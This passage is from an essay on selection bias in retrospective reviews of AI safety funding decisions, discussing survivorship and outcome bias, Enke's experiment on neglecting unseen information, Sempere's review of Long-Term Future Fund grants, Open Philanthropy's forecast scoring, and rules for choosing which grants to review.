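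None of these methods can recover a kind of decision that nobody ever reviews. In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, a guide for medical statisticians, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that when some people have no chance of being in one of the groups under comparison, the data may not determine the quantity a researcher wanted to estimate, and they give advice on choosing a different quantity that the data can support. In reviews of past decisions, the obvious example is the missed opportunity. If missed opportunities had no chance of being reviewed, the correction would divide zero reviews by a probability of zero. If the community missed 50 opportunities and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of review, there is still a 61 per cent chance that nobody would have reviewed any of them, and the corrected estimate would then be zero.

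Giving more weight to the omissions that do come to light wouldn't solve this. Most of them surface when a funder changes course, so the extra weight would go to omissions that somebody had already begun to correct.

### When a few decisions matter most

The best argument for selective review is that decisions differ too much in importance to be counted equally. FTX's collapse did more damage than a hundred failed grants, and founding a leading AI company may matter more than everything else the community has done. If a few decisions account for most of the consequences, it makes sense to study the disasters first and leave the small failures and successes alone. The invented example can test this argument.

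Suppose one of the 24 reviewed failures was a disaster that did 100 units of harm, and every other success or failure counts for 1 unit. With 140 successes, 59 ordinary failures and the disaster, the true total is 140 − 59 − 100 = −19. The reviewed record has only 7 successes and 23 ordinary failures alongside the disaster, so its total is 7 − 23 − 100 = −116. The reviewed total is far too low, but it has the right sign and most of it comes from the disaster, so someone who studied only the disaster would have learned the most important thing about this community's record.

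If one of the 133 unreviewed successes were worth 100 units instead of 1, the true total would rise to +80, and the community would have done more good than harm. The reviewed total would still be −116, because that success is not among the 31 reviewed decisions.

If a few decisions account for most of the consequences, finding the large successes is as important as finding the large failures, but reviewers who wait for disasters will find only failures. A prevented catastrophe leaves none of the bankruptcies, lawsuits and witnesses that a disaster does, and nobody knows whether the community has prevented one. The reviewed total would also omit any large failure that nobody noticed, such as a grant that sped up dangerous research.

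Dividing by the review rates doesn't solve this problem even when the rates are exactly right. Suppose the large success had the same 5 per cent chance of a review as any other success, while the disaster was certain to get one and so needs no extra weight. Nineteen times out of 20, nobody reviews the large success, and the corrected total is about −20. One time in 20, somebody does review it, so it counts 20 times, like every other reviewed success, and the corrected total is about +1,980. Over many repetitions these results would average +80, the correct total, but the community has only one history, and the estimate from it would be badly wrong either way.

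The case for studying disasters first is stronger when the purpose is to find out why decisions fail. Medical researchers who study a rare disease often work this way, comparing the habits of nearly all the patients with those of a much smaller share of healthy people. Suppose that 45 of the 60 failures in the example had relied on a friend's recommendation, and 60 of the 140 successes had. Among the reviewed decisions, about 18 of the 24 failures and 3 of the 7 successes would then have relied on one. The failure rate for decisions that relied on a friend would appear to be 86 per cent, when the true rate is 43. But in both the full set and the reviewed record, the odds of failure would be four times as high for these decisions as for the others.

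That works only if the reviewer also looks at the seven successes, and if whether a decision gets reviewed depends only on how it turned out. The AI safety community's reviewers often meet neither condition. They seldom study successes, and they are more likely to review a failed grant between friends than one between strangers because friendship makes a better story, so friendship would look more dangerous than it is. Seven successes is also a very small sample. If five of the seven had happened to rely on a friend, the difference between the groups would almost have vanished.

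People who want to start with disasters may also believe that organisations learn more from failure than from success. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that the usual statistical method for detecting learning from failure finds strong evidence of it even in random data. One cause is a mechanical link built into the calculation, and another is a known fault in how such calculations test for significance. Organisations may still learn from their failures, but the studies that used this method are poor evidence that they do.

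### When selection makes a record look better

Selective review can also make a record look better than it is. If reviewers in the example had examined 40 per cent of the successes and 5 per cent of the failures, they would have found 56 successes and 3 failures. The community would then appear to fail 5 per cent of the time instead of 30.

Business advice often has this fault, and the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell explained why in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other companies, but they can watch only the ones that survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. In such a sample, a risky practice can appear to improve performance even if it makes no difference across all the companies that tried it.

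In another invented example, fifty cautious companies each earn 5 per cent a year. Fifty risky companies also average 5 per cent, but half earn 15 per cent, while the other half lose 5 per cent and close. An observer later finds 50 cautious companies earning 5 per cent and 25 risky ones earning 15, and advises everybody to take more risks. The advice is unfounded, because the two groups earned the same on average.

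Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky, 2004). The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these qualities were also needed "in order to fail spectacularly", since a founder who gives up early, or whom nobody believes, can't lose much of other people's money. Denrell also tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth. A habit that successful people share explains nothing until somebody checks whether unsuccessful people have it too. Some experts on "best practices" told Denrell that they hadn't studied failures, because they were interested in success.

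Until November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's company would have belonged in any sample of impressive survivors, and people studying it would have found a founder who thought big and persuaded investors. Denrell noticed that people call a risky decision visionary if it works and reckless if it doesn't, even when they know as much about the failure as about the success. This outcome bias adds to the error from leaving failed companies out of the sample, and better records alone would not remove it.

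Selective review also distorts the lessons drawn from the AI safety community's quieter successes. Alexander Berger's remark that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants depended on its staff recruiting a founder could easily persuade other funders to do the same. But they would first need to know how many of its disappointing grants began the same way, which a list of the best grants doesn't show. A reader who takes the growth of MATS as evidence for backing students' side projects would likewise need to know what happened to the others that funders backed. Those that folded probably have no website or alumni, and funders have little reason to mention them in an annual letter.

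Organisations that survive also write their own histories, while one that closes after 18 months usually leaves a last newsletter, a dead link and nobody to explain what went wrong.

#### Forecasts that came true

The same selection can distort a forecaster's record, because people remember correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 bold predictions, two of which come true, and the public remembers those two and one of the 18 that failed. The forecaster seems to be right two times out of three, when the real rate is one in ten.

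Denrell and Christina Fang of New York University went further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, arguing that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict them more often, so they will be among those who get one right, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains.

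They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on the quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists give to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events (six) also had the worst overall record, with forecasts that were off by 41.5 per cent on average, against 17.4 per cent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation, and credited the forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

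It is odd for a paper about the danger of striking individuals to rely on these two, but its argument also rests on the model and the experiments. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all" is too strong for AI. A forecaster who hardly ever makes extreme predictions deserves some credit when one comes true, because they are unlikely to have been guessing wildly.

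The community's most praised forecasts, such as Holden Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, were cautious, unlike a confident prediction of an inflation spike. The greater risk is in choosing whom to quote. Over 20 years, hundreds of people in and around the community have predicted when advanced AI would arrive and what it would do, so some were bound to be close. Quoting the accurate ones in 2026 shows that the community contained accurate forecasters. Finding out whether its members forecast better than other people would require scoring all their predictions, including those nobody has quoted since.

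#### Two errors that cancel

A community can have both problems at once, if its large failures become scandals and its small ones drop out of the record when the organisations responsible close. In this last invented example, half of all decisions fail, whether large or small.

| | Decisions | Failures | Reviewed failures | Reviewed successes | Failure share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
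| Large decisions | 20 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Small decisions | 400 | 200 | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| All decisions | 420 | 210 | 13 | 16 | 45% |

The overall figure of 45 per cent is close to the true 50 only because two large errors cancel. A donor who relied on these reviews would be too afraid of large projects and too confident about small ones. The question of whether the community's record looks better or worse than it deserves may therefore have no single answer.

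### Whether readers allow for what they are not shown

Selective review would do less harm if readers corrected for it. A reader who knows that newspapers prefer to report failures could adjust by assuming that many successes went unreported. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people make this kind of adjustment when it is fairly easy.

Participants in a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They earned more the closer their estimate was. Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the numbers, chosen according to the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100 and added lower ones only to reach a minimum of three. The participants then gave their final estimate.

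Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. They could therefore work out that after a guess of "above", any hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, and would be 70 on average. A comparison group received the same information without having to infer it, because the computer displayed a 70 for each hidden low number and a 130 for each hidden high one.

In one round, the participants who guessed "above" saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two hidden numbers as 70 each lowers the best estimate to 110, which was also the true average. The comparison group's mean estimate was 110, while the 74 people who had to allow for the hidden numbers themselves gave a mean estimate of 119.

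Enke measured the error on a scale from 0, for people who fully allowed for the hidden numbers, to 1, for people who averaged only what they could see. Across all eight rounds, people who had to make the inference scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the comparison group. Because of this error, their answers were worth €6.33 on average, against €10.32 for the comparison group.

Few participants consistently made a partial correction. About half followed a stable approach, and 87 per cent of those either allowed fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. The average error therefore comes largely from a mix of these two groups and participants who were inconsistent from one round to the next. If people read retrospectives in the same way, those who have thought about the missing cases and those who haven't could form very different pictures of the community from the same 31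 reviews.

Enke then tried to find out why people ignored the hidden numbers. Many seem not to have thought of them at all. Inability to do the sum was not the main reason, because nearly 80 per cent of those asked could give the average of numbers known to lie above or below 100. People ignored the hidden numbers more when Enke made the visible ones harder to add up, even though the hidden ones were no harder to infer. When the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no slant to correct, many people still averaged what they could see and forgot the rest.

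Practice didn't help another group, which did six extra rounds first. After every two rounds, these participants learned the right answer and what they would have earned, but they then made the same error as everybody else. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could see that others had reached different estimates from the same information, and most kept their own. A reminder worked better: when the instructions and the screen included a hint to pay attention to the numbers that were not shown, the median error fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3.

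These were abstract numbers in a laboratory, and the participants had no prior opinion about them. The task was also much easier than judging a community's record, because the participants knew that there were six numbers, what values they could take and exactly how the computer chose which to show. People reading about AI safety don't know how many decisions there were or why a reporter chose this one, so they probably correct for the selection even less. But many readers already suspect the press of preferring bad news, and may discount it without any hint.

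People make a similar mistake when they learn from others' results. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which players could see how other people's investments had turned out, and found strong evidence that players neglected the selection behind those results. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense because skilled investors reject more bad projects, so the visible results are further from what a new investor would get by picking at random.

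New donors to AI safety, such as newly rich Anthropic employees, are in a similar position. They can look up the projects Coefficient Giving has funded, but experienced grantmakers chose those projects and rejected others. A donor who expects the proposals they receive to be about as good will be disappointed, and cannot check beforehand because the rejected applications are confidential.

Enke's hint worked, which suggests that reviewers could reduce the error with little effort by saying how many similar decisions they did not examine. The FTX Future Fund's June 2022 review gave the total number of grants and investments, so readers at least knew how many it did not describe. Most accounts of the community's failures do not give such a number.

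## What complete lists of decisions show

A funder's list of grants has much the same advantage as the drug regulator's list of antidepressant trials. The funder adds each grant when it pays the money, so projects that later fail stay on the list beside those that succeed. Somebody who reviews every grant on the list will therefore find the true share of failures, apart from errors of judgement.

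This removes only the first layer of selection. The donor-supported Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made mostly small grants between 2017 and 2026, many of them for AI safety. It published most of these grants, but its list still has large gaps.

The list leaves out applications that the Long-Term Future Fund refused. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the fund, reported that it paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, which implies roughly 550 refusals. The fund published a separate list of projects that it had only just accepted or refused, to show donors what more money would buy. But it fictionalised the entries to protect applicants, so readers cannot follow up those projects.

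The list also leaves out people who never applied. In *April 2019* (2019), the fund's managers wrote that they had taken applications for about a month, then reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Some projects may therefore be on the list only because of when a donor gave. Other projects are left off for privacy. In the 16 months to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Over the next 11 months, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, 13 grantees with $529,819 did the same, and another 25 asked for anonymity.

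A reviewer may be unable to find the effects of even a famous project. In the comments under *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 forum post, two LTFF managers disagreed about the effects of an online game in which the player runs an AI that makes paperclips. The game reached more than 450,000 people in 11 days. One manager had never heard of anybody who took up technical AI safety because of it. The other knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that this was worth more than $100,000.

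### Sempere's review of the 2018 and 2019 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed every grant from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, except those where he had a conflict of interest. Forum readers had harshly criticised some of these grants when the fund announced them. Sempere was surprised to find that neither the fund nor any large donor had since gone back to see what became of them.

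He chose rounds that were at least two years old, so that grantees had had time to produce something. For each grant he ran a brief search on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and he contacted hardly anyone. This limited the work, and he also wanted to know how much an outsider could discover. He set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because people had told him things about those grants without expecting him to evaluate them. That left 23 grants worth $803,650.

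| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

The success rate depends most on the last row, the six grants with very little information. If all six failed, 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did as well as expected or better, and if all six succeeded, 17 did (74 per cent). Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41 to 76 per cent, because the grants he could not trace were larger than average.

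Sempere himself wrote of a "30 to 40% success rate", which does not neatly match the table. Even the most pessimistic reading gives 48 per cent of the grants, and the closest figure is the 41 per cent of the money. Adding the five grants he set aside, all as failures, gives 39 per cent of the grants and 33 per cent of the money. Those figures fit his range, but he said he had left those grants out of his percentages, so the match is probably a coincidence.

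The grants with unknown outcomes may have gone better than they appear. Sempere first assumed that a grantee with no trace online had achieved nothing. When he followed up some of these grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The figure of 48 per cent for the 23 grants therefore looks too low, though it is unclear by how much.

The meaning of "expected" is also unclear. When a reader asked, Sempere replied that he had judged each grant by whether the grantee achieved the purpose in the fund's write-up or something equally valuable. A modest project that did what it promised therefore counts as much as one that started a new field of research. Another reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99 per cent of the benefit without changing the table. Sempere agreed that ignoring the total value was one of the weaker parts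 of his post.

This is why readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same 23 grants. Sempere was instinctively disappointed, but thought the fund might be taking about the right amount of risk for a funder that expects a few large successes to make up for many failures. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another noticed that six grants had done better than expected, five as expected and six worse, and took this as a sign that the fund's managers had known what to expect.

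Sempere also found that people did much better when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. This is plausible, but the sample is tiny and he could see the results. He admitted in a comment that he might have rated research plans as vague because they had failed, which would be outcome bias.

### Verdicts too small to publish

Sempere wrote up every grant he evaluated but published only two of the write-ups. One concerned Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment and had received $39,000. The nine videos Miles had released since the grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 for his earlier ones. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He could not tell whether the viewers went on to do anything. Three years later, one of the LTFF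 managers who disagreed about the paperclip game said that some people trace their decision to work on AI safety to these videos.

The other published entry concerned Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who had received $50,000 for a rationalist community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, relying largely on Matyuhin's account.

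Sempere kept the other entries private because he thought publishing them might hurt people. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them worse. He believed that most of them had taken a reasonable risk that did not work out. His verdicts were also speculative, and a mistake would harm one identifiable person. He saw a public benefit in releasing everything, and he asked forum readers how they would weigh it against the possible harm. One 2019 grantee said they would be happy for him to publish their evaluation. Another reader guessed that this grantee was one of the five Sempere had not evaluated.

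The six grants that he rated below expectations came to $190,000, or about $32,000 each. Naming a researcher over a sum like that could easily do more harm than the money would have done good, so there can be decent reasons to keep such failures private. Outsiders can still learn roughly how often small grants failed, but because the individual verdicts are private, they can't dispute them or find out why any project went wrong.

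He did share the full version with some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. Someone else who read it said few of the verdicts were surprising and a regular forum reader could probably guess most of them. If so, insiders already knew much of what the review contained, but an ordinary donor had no way to know it.

The executive director of EA Funds, the organisation that housed the LTFF, welcomed the review and wanted to pay people to do more of them. One idea was to give $2,000 to the writer of any evaluation that received more than 120 points from readers' votes, whether it was positive or negative. This would have favoured evaluations of subjects that forum readers already found interesting, so a thorough but dull review of 50 career grants might have earned nothing.

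### Later reviews of the fund

The 28 grants Sempere reviewed were about 3 per cent of the grants the LTFF eventually made. Later reviewers mostly examined how the fund worked or a single grant.

Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it to donors. Its researchers concluded in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. They also thought it needed to record its reasons for grants better and answer applicants faster. They recommended the LTFF and allocated it half the budget of their own new fund. They spent about 10 researcher-days on each organisation they evaluated, including planning and correspondence, so they had little time to find out what had happened to past grantees.

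They gave the other half to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, disclosed that Giving What We Can had itself started the fund and written its public communications, that it and Longview both belonged to Effective Ventures, and that Longview had shown the evaluators its reasoning on only some of its past grants, with parts redacted. The evaluators saw only one case in which Longview had seriously considered a project and then declined it. They found the reasoning impressive, but since Longview controlled what they saw, their view is weak evidence about the grants they did not see.

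*Review of Past Grants* started from a complete list, the public grants database of EA Funds. It picked out $100,000 that the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game explaining the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, no trace of the game could be found. The post also mentions "numerous other cases, many even worse", but it doesn't list them or give the number of grants that went well, so the fund's failure rate can't be worked out from it.

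The manager who evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. The fund had made it when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and the manager would probably not make it again. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and explained that grantees send the fund progress reports every six months. So the fund had information about nearly all its grants, including the private ones, and a review based on those reports would have been much more complete than Sempere's web searches.

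One commenter had checked in 2022 and found that EA Funds had received about $50 million in donations but had never published an assessment of its past grants. Somebody pointed out Sempere's review, which the commenter had not known about. A fund manager said EA Funds had since commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the results, and hoped to prioritize better public reviews in the second half of 2024.

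Few recent reviews seem to start from a full list of AI safety grants. In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing the fund, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, the same day. EA Funds (2026) wrote that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million and had been highly impactful, but did not break down how those grants had turned out. Three months later, when Young asked LessWrong readers about mistakes in FTX regranting, the first answers relied on memory and hearsay rather than an audit.

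In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's lead manager argued that a new team should not inherit the fund's name and reputation, because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This is fair to donors and to the new team, but it leaves nobody with an obvious reason to review the old record, since the managers have moved on and the new fund has its own grants to defend. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* likewise says that the 2023 evaluation does not carry over to the successor. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

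Two other recent efforts come close to a complete review. Scott Alexander runs a small grants programme through his blog, and an archive page headed *Good Ancestors* preserves part of his update on what happened to its grants after one to three years. He goes through them in numbered order, including those that failed and those whose recipients sent no update. One recipient lost an election and then joined an AI policy think tank. The next, a journal of unconventional research, had sent no update, so Alexander looked it up and found that it had published about two dozen articles of very uneven quality and closed in 2025. He was reviewing his own choices, and many of the grants had nothing to do with AI.

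MATS counts outcomes for people instead of projects. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger repeated the figure in his 2026 letter and disclosed that his wife had recently joined the MATS staff. MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so the figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for applicants who narrowly missed a place.

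### Grantmakers who score their own predictions

When Open Philanthropy staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. Staff later mark the predictions true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports the results for the whole organisation. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 382 true and 361 false.

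Prieto used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, a modest result. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21.

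The funder's staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning that things they thought 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time. The clear exception was predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them.

Open Philanthropy's staff were much weaker at telling in advance which events would happen, scoring 0.037 on a measure of this skill that runs from 0 to 0.25. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every grant the same average chance of success, but such forecasts don't help in choosing between grants. Luke Muehlhauser attributed the low score to staff writing most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and said that doing better would take real research into each question. Prieto was unsure the research would be worth the time.

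These figures measure how well staff predicted events, not how often grants failed. A prediction can come true because something went badly, and staff also predicted events that the grantee did not control, such as whether anybody would run a certain kind of vaccine trial. Prieto combined all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including chicken welfare and pandemics, so the figures don't show how accurate the AI safety staff were. A quarter of the programme areas had scores no better than chance, but Prieto did not say which. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and could have favoured themselves in unclear cases.

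Timing also affects which predictions get scored. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, more than a third of those that were ready. Many were about grants that Open Philanthropy might renew, because staff wait until the renewal to score them. If those grants were going better than average, the scored predictions include too few successes. Townsend reported that Longview checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant. Its checked forecasts therefore include too many successes, because funders seldom renew the grants that went worst.

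Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were still making and tracking predictions. This practice is the most systematic review of ordinary decisions by any funder of AI safety, because staff record what they expect before they know the outcome. But outsiders have seen only the averages, so they can't tell which grants disappointed the people who made them.

### The lists themselves

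All such reviews depend on someone keeping a good list. In March 2025 Berger wrote that the public grants database of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work, and that Open Philanthropy might retire it. The database generally included only money from Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy did not want to take credit for other donors' grants or confuse them with those of Good Ventures.

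In 2024, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 per cent of the money raised or directed by the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from them, out of just over $1 billion. A database that still followed the old rule would therefore miss about a fifth of that year's giving, and the share will grow if the funder keeps attracting new donors, as it hopes to. The missing grants are unlikely to be typical, because any grants it arranged for work that Good Ventures would not fund must have come from other donors, and so stayed out of the database.

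The EA Funds database covers smaller grants. When it launched, EA Funds said that it would list each public grant with the fund that made it, the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project. Fund managers had previously written reports explaining their grants, which took them a lot of time. A database is easier to keep complete, but its entries do not include the reasons for a grant or its result. An independent site, *EA Grants Database*, combines the published data of the main funders. It saves a reviewer days of work, but it cannot include grants that the funders do not publish.

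### Choosing decisions without a crisis

A reviewer who has a list still needs a rule for choosing which decisions to examine, because few people can examine them all. The rule should not depend on how the decisions turned out.

The simplest way to choose which decisions to review is by date. Sempere reviewed whole funding rounds once they were two years old, and Open Philanthropy scores predictions when they fall due. This works well if reviewers keep to the schedule. It suits projects whose results appear within a few years, but would have suited early alignment research less well, because some of that research took much longer to prove useful or useless.

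Another rule is to choose what to review by size. Open Philanthropy's staff attach more predictions to larger grants, and Giving What We Can chose to review the LTFF partly because its own donors gave a lot to the fund. It also used a survey of 16 fundraising organisations and limited itself to two funds per cause. Reviewing the largest grants first covers the most money per hour of work. But some of the most important grants are small, as the first one to MATS was, and the new Transformative AI Fund exists because its managers think a first $25,000 often determines whether a project happens.

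Neither Sempere nor Giving What We Can nor Open Philanthropy reviewed a random sample of grants, although that would be the way to estimate a failure rate with the least work. If a reviewer drew a random sample of 40 of the LTFF's 820 grants and found that 16 had failed, the failure rate for the whole fund would probably be between 25 and 55 per cent. That range is wide, but it is narrower than the one left by the grants with unknown outcomes in Sempere's review, measured by money. The reviewer would also have time to contact all 40 grantees properly.

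Random samples often miss rare successes. If eight of the 820 grants had produced most of the fund's benefit, there would be about a two in three chance that none was among the 40 sampled. A funder that relies on a few large successes would do better to combine the rules, for example by reviewing every grant its managers had marked in advance as a long shot with a large possible benefit, plus a random sample of the rest. One commenter under *Review of Past Grants* proposed marking long shots in advance so that nobody could later excuse an ordinary failure as a bold bet.

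One commenter there suggested emailing every grantee an automatic form that contained the original application and asked how well they had met their aims, then auditing a random selection of the answers to encourage honesty. Another suggested spending 2 per cent of the money on an outside evaluator. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 over three years, which the commenter thought would pay a competent person for four to six months. A third thought 2 to 8 per cent was reasonable but doubted that funders would like it. An LTFF manager wrote that public reviews of past grants would be among their top priorities if they had more time.

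The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. The reports are to assess the fund's impact and include private grants in the totals, though those grants will not appear in the public database. EA Funds asked people to judge the fund by these reports instead of by its launch announcement. It also warned donors that most grants would return little or nothing and that an occasional great success would have to make up for the rest. A list of failures will not show whether this approach has worked, so the fund would need to say beforehand how many successes it expects and how large they would have to be.
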